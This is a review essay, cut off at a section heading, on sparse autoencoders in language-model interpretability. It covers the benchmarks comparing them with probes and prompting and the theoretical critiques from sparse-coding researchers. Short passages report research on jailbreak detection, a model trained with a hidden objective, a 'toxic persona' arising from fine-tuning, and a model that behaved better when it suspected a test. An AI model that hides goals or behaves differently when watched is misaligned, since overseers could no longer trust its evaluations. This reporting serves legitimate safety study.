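Safety-motivated groups were early to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to large language models, and the value of that lead depends on whether SAEs do anything better than simpler methods. Until late 2024, most researchers judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how readable their features looked. An SAE can do well on both measures and still be less useful than a linear probe or a well-written prompt.

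Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made this complaint in May 2024 in *EIS XIII*, a post about Anthropic's features for Claude 3 Sonnet. He compared Anthropic's paper with predictions he had published beforehand. The paper contained the demonstrations he had thought most likely, such as striking examples of features, but not the harder tasks, such as finding an unknown fault in the model. Casper concluded that Anthropic had not shown SAEs to be competitive for finding and fixing faults, and he worried that publicity for this kind of work could be mistaken for progress on safety.

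Few others had made such comparisons either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs helped with a practical task and two in which they did not. In one of those two, SAE features were worse than existing methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (January 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two tasks, using two layers from each of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. Language models wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

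In the detection task, a method has to tell which texts contain the concept. Some of the test texts use a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (a), relevance to the instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean

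3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while an answer that talks only about the concept and ignores the instruction gets nothing.

One of the simplest competitors was the difference of means. It subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. These are some of the average scores:

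| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
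| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored these labels and chose the feature that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the detection task was fairly easy, and even a well-chosen SAE feature did almost no better than word counts.

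Labels do not explain the steering scores, since SAE features that detected concepts better did not steer better. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered even worse than SAEs, so steering with a direction that indicates a concept evidently does not always produce that concept.

Academics ran the test, most of them computational linguists at Stanford, including Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety projects, paid for part of the research. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, advised on how to select SAE features.

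### Better features for steering

Several academic groups replied that the steering results said more about the choice of features than about SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. Their test for output features has three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's dictionary vector by the matrix that turns the model's final state into scores for each token, and note the 20 tokens with the highest scores.
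2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strengthen the feature a great deal.
3. Check how far this raises the probability and rank of the most favoured of those 20 tokens.

One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" but hardly changes the output. When the researchers strengthened it, the model first wrote ordinary text and eventually only repeated "school". When they strengthened a feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair", the model wrote coherent sentences about a girl's hair. Few features were good at both detecting patterns in the input and steering the output. Features that detect input patterns dominated the early layers, and features that steer the output dominated the late ones.

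Using a filter that discards weak features, Arad and colleagues raised the SAE score on AxBench for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from the original study's 0.191 to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 in layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. The filter accounts for only part of the difference, because their SAE scores without it were already 0.293 and 0.387. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts that the discarded features represented, while the LoRA scores (0.602 and 0.580) cover all the concepts.

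*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, replaced the labels on SAE features by matching the features with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With the 50 best matches per forum, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and it also did better than before, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The matching also needs labelled data, so it gives up one of the main attractions of an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for use in a product.

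Choosing which features to steer with is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering. Adding other features whose directions are similar to a linear probe's can help, perhaps because the dictionary has split one concept among several features.

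### Linear probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on SAE features outperform those trained on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with ones trained directly on the model's activations, using logistic regression and four other standard methods.

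With so many SAEs and settings, one is bound to beat the other methods on some test set by luck. The researchers therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, as a practitioner would, and then applied it to new data. They measured whether adding SAEs to the available methods improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAEs slightly lowered average accuracy.

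The researchers expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less prone to learning accidental patterns. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these tests, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

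Some apparent successes of SAEs disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the competing methods. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary classifiers on a single dataset. Their SAE classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, not only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the SAEs' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell back to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text.

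SAEs also seemed good at exposing faulty data, but so was logistic regression. One SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical judgements, and the answers of three language models contradicted about a quarter of the labels in a sample. The feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the researchers could have found the errors with either method. In another dataset, both methods revealed that text written by an AI was more likely to end in a full stop.

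Kantamneni and Joshua Engels were at MIT and did the project in the MATS programme for AI safety, with Nanda as senior author. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call their results "substantially more negative" than their own earlier results, posted a few months before.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published its own negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect whether a user is asking a model for something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be able to do something useful that other methods can't.

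The classifier had to handle jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It also had to recognise harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as "How many words are in the following text?" followed by a dangerous question. The researchers trained it on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 from different sources, with kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data.

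- An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of jailbreak.
- A single SAE feature could not even separate the training examples.
- About 20 SAE features were enough for the training data and similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds.
- Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent, so picking the wrong features did not fully explain the failure.

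The SAEs did help the team notice formatting differences between harmful and harmless examples, such as a closing bracket at the end. The team removed these differences before the final comparison. Removing them may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, since the linear probe might otherwise have relied on these differences and generalised badly.

Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. They said that the probing result alone would not have justified this, but that other groups had found similar problems and the few successes were on narrow or artificial tasks. They expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

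### Looking for unknown concepts

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on SAEs since 2023, disagreed about what the probing tests showed. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers than a linear probe. He thought the tests addressed a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few understandable concepts. If a classifier that nobody tries to interpret wins, he argued, that counts against interpretability in general and not only against SAEs. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a small gap, but that a large one suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

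A commenter in the same discussion added that the tests used a human definition of harm. The model's concept may differ slightly, and an SAE that correctly captured that concept would perform worse on the tests than a probe trained on the human definition.

Marks agreed that some hopes had been too high, and he thought the many people who had hoped for the complete feature list of enumerative safety had good reason to change their minds. He was content to treat SAEs as a kind of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He saw more promise for SAEs in cases where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. In one experiment, he and his colleagues had removed gender from a classifier of professions without any gender labels, by deleting SAE features that a person judged irrelevant. But it was later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well,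 which weakened the example.

In June 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues at Cornell and Berkeley made a similar distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. AxBench and the probing studies all start with a concept that the researcher can name. With labelled examples of that concept, supervised training can fit a direction to it directly, while an SAE is limited to the features it happened to learn. An SAE has an advantage when researchers don't know what to look for, such as when social scientists want to know why some headlines attract more readers.

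Companies have used SAEs in this way to compare versions of a model. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields, after which it behaved badly in unrelated conversations. They compared SAE features before and after this training and found a "toxic persona" feature that they could use to increase or suppress the bad behaviour. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic says that features for fake or suspicious content became more active during training. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good behaviour seemed to depend partly on suspecting a test. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also contains an analysis of SAE features.

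These case studies are the best examples of safety researchers learning something from SAEs that they had not set out to find, but they seldom include a serious attempt to find the same thing with a simpler method. In an Anthropic experiment from March 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Three teams succeeded, with SAEs among their tools. Marks, who worked on the experiment, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the objective.

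### Benchmarks, random networks and random seeds

*SAEBench* (2025) aimed to replace the usual measures of SAE quality with more informative ones. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project, and Marks and Nanda supervised it, so this correction came largely from people close to the safety groups. The eight evaluations include automated interpretability scores, classification with a few features, removal of unwanted knowledge, and feature absorption. The researchers applied them to more than 200 SAEs of eight types and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on other measures. Nested dictionaries, for example, were much better at separating concepts than their reconstruction accuracy would suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight and statistically insignificant improvement from older to newer designs on their own 113 datasets.

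In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability scores for the resulting features were similar to those for features from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which token it has received, so an SAE can find readable features for individual tokens in it. A high score is therefore no evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, and interventions on features are better evidence.

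*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related comparison between fully trained SAEs and SAEs in which some parts kept their random starting values. The partly random SAEs came close to the fully trained ones in readability, classification and editing. On artificial data with known features, trained SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. Conjecture's 2022 results on simpler artificial data were much more encouraging.

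The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features had a counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed. Top-k SAEs were less stable across seeds than older SAEs with an L1 penalty. Anthropic had found closely matching features in two separately trained transformers in 2023, but its researchers had selected those features for close study. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

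### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In January 2026, Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who had led the AxBench study, returned to neurons with two colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for overseeing AI. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour.

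Their main test was agreement between subject and verb. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the average difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To test a circuit C, the researchers replaced every component outside it with its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the complete model and ∅ is the model with all the components replaced. If m is 4 for the complete model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything replaced, faithfulness is 0.75. A good circuit also has to be necessary, so the researchers checked that replacing the circuit itself destroyed the behaviour.

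Earlier studies had found that circuits of neurons needed many more components than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices in those studies. First, the studies used the coordinates of each MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. The layer mixes its neurons into this output, which has fewer dimensions and whose coordinates have no special meaning. Using the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the studies' estimates of each component's importance were less accurate than those from Arora and colleagues' method, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the input in question.

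With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits built from the features of Llama Scope, a set of SAEs from Fudan University, were no smaller at the same faithfulness. Using neurons also avoids the SAEs' reconstruction error and requires no extra training.

The researchers then repeated Anthropic's example about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's answer in the expected way. In most of 50 such questions, weakening a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

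This weakens the case that circuit tracing needed dictionaries that take a lot of compute to train, but it does not show that neurons have only one meaning. A polysemantic neuron can play a clear part in one task and a different part in another. Arora and colleagues also admit that a circuit of hundreds of neurons is too large for a person to read easily, and most of their evidence comes from simple, artificial sentences. The example and much of the procedure came from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, so the safety groups' contribution here may lie more in the questions and the tracing method than in the SAEs.

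### The standing of SAEs in 2026

Some critics concluded from results like these that the whole approach was mistaken. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and can't be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. They cited Google DeepMind's decision as a recent example in a long series of disappointments. They recommended a top-down approach that Hendrycks had helped to develop, which uses directions for whole concepts such as honesty. AxBench gives this approach mixed support, since simple directions beat SAEs at detecting concepts, but most of those directions steered models poorly.

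In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team proposed a "pragmatic" approach in which researchers start with a concrete safety problem and try the simplest method first. The company released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, so it was still supplying SAEs to others even though it no longer treated improving them as a priority. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers had tried another remedy from *Toy Models of Superposition*, training small transformers with mostly zero weights so that their circuits would be easier to read. Anthropic has continued to use SAEs and transcoders, alongside other methods, to study its models.

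The safety groups quickly did much of the correcting themselves. Most of the negative results of early 2025 appeared within about three months of one another, less than a year after the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Academics contributed AxBench and the tests on random networks. Google DeepMind's public SAEs made much of this work far less expensive.

Barez and colleagues treat SAEs as one family of feature-extraction methods and compare them with older factorisation methods, supervised directions and models designed to be interpretable from the start. Their survey also covers newer tools that describe activations directly in words. They list dead and duplicate features, absorption and instability across seeds among the known failures of SAEs. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suited to the dangerous failures that testing a model's behaviour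 can't reveal. They also count diverting resources from other safety work among the field's risks.

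## Sparse-coding researchers take up the problem again

Many of the faults that researchers had found in SAEs by 2025 were old problems in sparse coding. Signal-processing researchers had long known, for instance, that a quick method can't reliably distinguish similar dictionary elements, and that dictionary learning can converge to a poor solution. From 2024, academics trained in neuroscience, signal processing and machine learning traced the faults of SAEs to particular simplifications in the 2023 design, and often proposed fixes from their own fields.

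### The limits of a one-pass encoder

O'Neill and Klindt, of the Australian National University and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, studied the encoder. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes it predicts and the best possible codes. "Amortised" means that most of the computation is done once, during training, rather than in a new search for every input, which Olshausen and Field's method requires.

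Their proof that the gap can't be zero is short. Suppose N features share a layer with only M dimensions, two or more features can be active at once, and a full search could recover every code. The encoder receives x = Dz, so before the ReLU it computes

W_enc D z = Az

where A is an N-by-N matrix. Its rank is at most M, because everything passes through M dimensions. For non-negative codes and an encoder without biases, the argument runs as follows:

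1. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the output must be 1 in position i and zero elsewhere. Aᵢᵢ must therefore be 1. The other entries in that column can be zero or negative, because the ReLU removes negative values.
2. If features i and j are both active at strength 1, position i must still be 1. This requires Aᵢᵢ + Aᵢⱼ = 1, so Aᵢⱼ must be zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so A must be the identity matrix, which has rank N. This is impossible if M is smaller than N.

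This explains the errors with the 120-degree dictionary in the first section. The off-diagonal entries of A were −1/2, so the encoder was correct when one feature was active but halved the strengths when two were. By the theorem, any other weights would also make such errors on some codes.

The proof does not give the size of the errors, so O'Neill and Klindt measured them on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, an iterative search recovered the codes over 10 per cent better than an SAE, measured by correlation with the true codes. An encoder with an extra hidden layer recovered the codes only slightly better than the SAE, but its dictionary was about 10 per cent closer to the true one.

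They then trained both kinds of encoder on GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 features each. At about 40 active features per token, the extra layer reduced the normalised reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051. GPT-4 described 200 features and predicted from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its success rate was similar for both encoders.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might find features the model itself can't access. The GPT-2 test shows that a stronger encoder's features can be just as readable, but not that GPT-2 uses them. Showing that would have required interventions. Google DeepMind's researchers had also tried replacing the encoder with a search after training, so the safety groups knew about the encoder's weakness by 2024.

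### Choosing features one at a time

The encoder also affects which dictionary an SAE learns. A single encoder pass recovers a code reliably only if the dictionary's elements overlap very little. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue that training therefore favours nearly orthogonal dictionaries, even when the concepts in the data are closely related. They replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, the greedy search from 1993, and trained the dictionary through all of its steps. This technique, called unrolling, goes back to Gregor and LeCun's 2010 work on learned iterations.

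In the earlier example of two features with an inner product of 0.9, one step of soft thresholding wrongly activated d₂ for x = d₁. Matching pursuit selects d₁ at strength 1, which leaves no remainder, so d₂ correctly stays at zero. But matching pursuit does badly when both features are present. For x = d₁ + d₂, it selects d₁ at strength 1.9 and then d₂ at 0.19, although both true strengths are 1. Costa and colleagues use a version that looks for the largest positive match, and further steps of it do not change these strengths.

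In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the same researchers built an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts. Eleven were general, and three of these each had three specific concepts under them. General and specific concepts had orthogonal directions, while concepts on the same level could overlap. Standard SAEs showed feature absorption. Nested dictionaries kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between specific concepts of the same kind. The matching-pursuit SAE kept the levels apart and preserved those relations until concepts within a level overlapped too much.

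On four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features. One of the four was CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for pictures and captions, even though CLIP places both in the same space. The matching-pursuit SAE learned more features that respond to both, perhaps because the shared content is easier to find once the first few steps have removed what is specific to pictures or text.

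*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the design as a way to test assumptions and does not claim it is the best SAE. The design is also slow, because a code with 50 active features takes about 50 comparisons with the dictionary instead of one. This would be a serious problem for dictionaries with millions of features.

### Boundaries between concepts

Even a perfect search can only return codes of the permitted kind. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes several activation functions as projections, which replace the encoder's raw output with the closest permitted code. ReLU permits any non-negative code, and top-k permits only those with at most k active entries. If the raw output is (0.8, −0.3, 0.5), ReLU gives (0.8, 0, 0.5) and top-k with k = 1 gives (0.8, 0, 0).

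This determines each feature's receptive field, a neuroscience term for the inputs to which a cell responds. A ReLU feature responds wherever w·x + b is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. No ReLU feature responds to the middle one alone, because any feature that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3. Top-k features compete, so their boundaries are more flexible, but a top-k encoder uses the same number of features for a simple concept as for a complicated one.

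Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder without these two restrictions and named it SpaDE, for "sparsemax distance encoder". It measures how far the input is from a learned prototype for each feature:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₘ‖²)

Sparsemax, a function from 2016, maps a vector to the closest one whose entries are non-negative and add up to one. Many of these entries are usually exactly zero. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the input 2 has the code (0, 1, 0) and the input 1.5 has the code (1/2, 1/2, 0). The middle feature is active only for inputs between 1 and 3.

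In a test with artificial clusters in two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU features detected a cluster perfectly if a straight line could separate it from the others. For other clusters, their F1 score was at most 0.5, while SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds. Another test used five clusters whose dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. Top-k SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small k suited all five.

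The evidence from real networks is limited. The main test on an image model used ten classes of photographs and 200 features. SpaDE's features matched individual classes best, but the classes were mutually exclusive, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on such concepts. SpaDE's codes are based on distances to prototypes, so they resemble soft clustering. This suits photographs of either a fish or a petrol pump, but superposition is about how a network represents many concepts at once.

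### Concepts that form a curve

A standard SAE also treats each concept as a single direction. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can describe. A circle is a simple example of a manifold, the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a circle to show how an SAE can represent a manifold. Four features that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two of them. A sparsity penalty encourages the SAE to cover the circle with many features, each active on a short arc. If only one feature may be active at a time, the best evenly spaced dictionary leaves about 18 per cent of the squared length unexplained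 with 4 features, 5 per cent with 8, and 0.6 per cent with 24.

The loss therefore keeps falling as the dictionary grows, although the additional features represent nothing new. An SAE might use its capacity on these features instead of on rarer concepts. Anthropic and OpenAI planned their largest SAEs by extrapolating the loss, but a loss curve alone doesn't show whether a larger dictionary is finding new concepts or dividing old ones more finely. The toy example does not show how much of this happens in a language model.

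*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) concludes that SAEs could in principle represent a manifold with a compact group of features, but in practice spread it over many local and partly redundant ones. The group still captures the manifold's geometry, but a researcher who inspects one feature at a time will miss it. The paper recommends tools that treat groups of features as units.

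Sparse-coding researchers had combined these ideas before. In 2018, Yubei Chen, Dylan Paiton and Bruno Olshausen published the sparse manifold transform, which describes images with a sparse dictionary and then arranges the dictionary elements so that gradual changes in a scene become smooth paths. Chen and Olshausen later worked on the 2021 dictionary for BERT.

### Tokens in sequence

The loss of an SAE is a sum over tokens, so it would be the same if we shuffled all the tokens in the training text after the language model had processed them. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probability. They use the argument with which Olshausen and Field justified sparse coding in 1997. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty λR(z) for each token amounts to looking for the most probable codes under the prior

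P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The prior is a product of identical factors, so it assumes that the codes of different tokens are independent and that the expected number of active features is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

The activations of two language models looked very different. Up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activations could be predicted from those of the previous 500 tokens, and the activations took up more dimensions as the text went on. The prior does not prevent a feature from staying active through a whole passage, but the training does not encourage this.

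Lubana and colleagues therefore split the code in two:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

An attention layer predicts p_t, the predictable part, using the earlier tokens, and n_t is an ordinary sparse code of the remainder. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long separated slowly changing signals from surprising new ones. The method reconstructed activations of Gemma 2 2B about as accurately as standard SAEs. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and much less similar across events, while standard SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, and SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one.

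One drawback is that the predictable part isn't sparse and doesn't provide a short list of features to label. Lubana and colleagues described features only for the sparse part. In a late layer of a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated, and they suggest that standard SAEs may suit such layers better.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the whole code sparse. They noticed that many SAE features respond to trivial patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, and wanted some features to follow the topic of a text. A fifth of the features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as in a nested dictionary. These features also have to be similar for neighbouring tokens. For a batch of neighbouring pairs, the main part of the additional loss is the average of

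−log(exp s(hᵢ, hᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(hᵢ, hⱼ′))

where hᵢ is the code of a token in these features, hᵢ′ is the code of the token before it, and s is the cosine similarity. With two pairs, the loss is 0.31 if each token matches only its own neighbour and 0.69 if all the codes are the same. The features therefore can't satisfy the requirement by never changing.

Classifiers that used these SAEs were much better than those that used other SAEs at recognising the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at recognising parts of speech. The test of which question a token came from favours the method, because a feature trained to stay constant within a text will help to identify that text.

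### Whether there is one right dictionary

In the previous section's seed experiments, dictionaries trained on the same data shared only a minority of their features. This could mean that there is no single right dictionary, or that one exists and training fails to find it.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its hidden causes, apart from harmless changes such as their order. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, connected research on identifiability with compressed sensing. Their argument has two steps:

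- Hidden causes z, such as the objects in a scene, produce an image g(z), and a network f turns the image into activations. A theorem from 2024 states that if the network has learned to classify images perfectly, and some further assumptions hold, f(g(z)) is a linear function of z.
- The activations then equal Φz for some matrix Φ. If few causes are active at a time, sparse coding can recover z from them.

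As an illustration, they added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. This also worked in about ten other examples, but not when they added the pixels instead of the activations.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the two steps do not yet fit together. The theorem in the first step assumes as many dimensions as causes, which rules out superposition, and compressed sensing assumes that Φ is known. So far, the argument gives a reason to expect that a correct dictionary exists, but does not prove it for any real network.

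They also raise a problem that no encoder can solve. If a network adds up the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", the sum is the same for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square. Cognitive scientists have studied this "binding problem" for decades. Since networks can often distinguish such scenes, they must represent some information in another way, and a dictionary of single attributes will miss it.

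The other possibility is that training gets stuck. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses this in terms of spurious minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. As long as every data point keeps the same active features, the reconstruction error is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder and in the decoder for a fixed encoder, but not in both together. For example, with one feature and x = 1, the error is (1 − we)², where e is the encoder weight and w the decoder weight. The pairs (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) both give zero error, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), does not. The formula for the error changes whenever a feature switches on or off for some data point, which is why the paper calls the problem "piecewise biconvex".

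Dead features are a simple example of training getting stuck, because small changes to their weights have no effect on the loss, even if very different weights would make them useful. Absorption is different because it can lower the loss, so a better training method would not remove it. Concern about poor solutions predates SAEs for language models. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2018 result that spurious minima are common even in simple two-layer ReLU networks.

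### From language to images and proteins

Researchers soon applied SAEs to other kinds of networks. In October 2023, the same month *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, David Klindt and another group of co-authors published a study that discussed the superposition hypothesis and included SAEs trained on the activations of image classifiers. Directions from k-means clustering scored higher than those from SAEs on the study's measure of interpretability. In 2024, Liv Gorton applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which the Circuits researchers had found polysemantic neurons.

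Biologists and medical researchers adopted the method within about a year. Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on a protein model in 2024, and Hindupur and colleagues report that features from such models match binding sites and other functional parts of proteins. Others applied SAEs to medical images in 2024 and to brain scans in 2025. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, released the genome model Evo 2 with an SAE analysis by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes.

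Some of these fields had long used sparse coding. Costa and colleagues cite applications in genomics from 2006 and in medical imaging from 2007. In that work, researchers decomposed the measurements themselves. The practice that spread after 2023 was using an SAE to decompose what a network has learned from the measurements.

### Who did the work and who paid for it

Much of the technical work came from a small group at Harvard. Thomas Fel, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Demba Ba co-wrote both matching-pursuit papers as well as *Projecting Assumptions* and *Priors in Time*, so agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

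Most of the named support for this work came from outside AI safety. The Bertarelli Foundation funded Valérie Costa. Harvard's Kempner Institute, set up with a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and a Harvard programme on the physics of intelligence provided computing power. *Priors in Time* is a more mixed case. Lubana had moved to Goodfire by then, Can Rager had a grant from the MATS programme, and the US National Science Foundation supported another co-author. Martin Wattenberg, also a co-author, had worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*.

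The academic projects were smaller than the companies' projects. Costa and colleagues presented their results on handwritten digits, with dictionaries of around 1,000 elements, at a 2025 workshop for small-scale research. Bhalla and colleagues used about 16,000 features and chose their models and layers to allow comparison with the SAEs on Neuronpedia. The dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were about a thousand times larger, and the academic experiments do not show whether the proposed repairs would work at that size.

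All seven papers by the groups around O'Neill, Klindt, Costa, Hindupur, Lubana and Bhalla cite *Towards Monosemanticity* and treat the SAEs that followed it as the method to explain or improve. Several of the researchers already had the necessary tools. Fel had treated concept extraction from image classifiers as dictionary learning in June 2023, and Ba and Bahareh Tolooshams, who also co-wrote the matching-pursuit papers, had published on unrolled sparse coding by 2022. But they wrote these papers on the faults of SAEs only after the safety groups had made SAEs popular.

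## Would academic machine learning have got there at about the same time?

Without the safety-motivated groups' work since 2020, Ba, Fel and the other sparse-coding researchers might have turned to language models a little later or stayed with images and signals. The evidence is indirect, and consists mainly of what academics were doing before 2023 and how often researchers in other fields make the same discovery independently.

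### Prior art and the charge of reinvention

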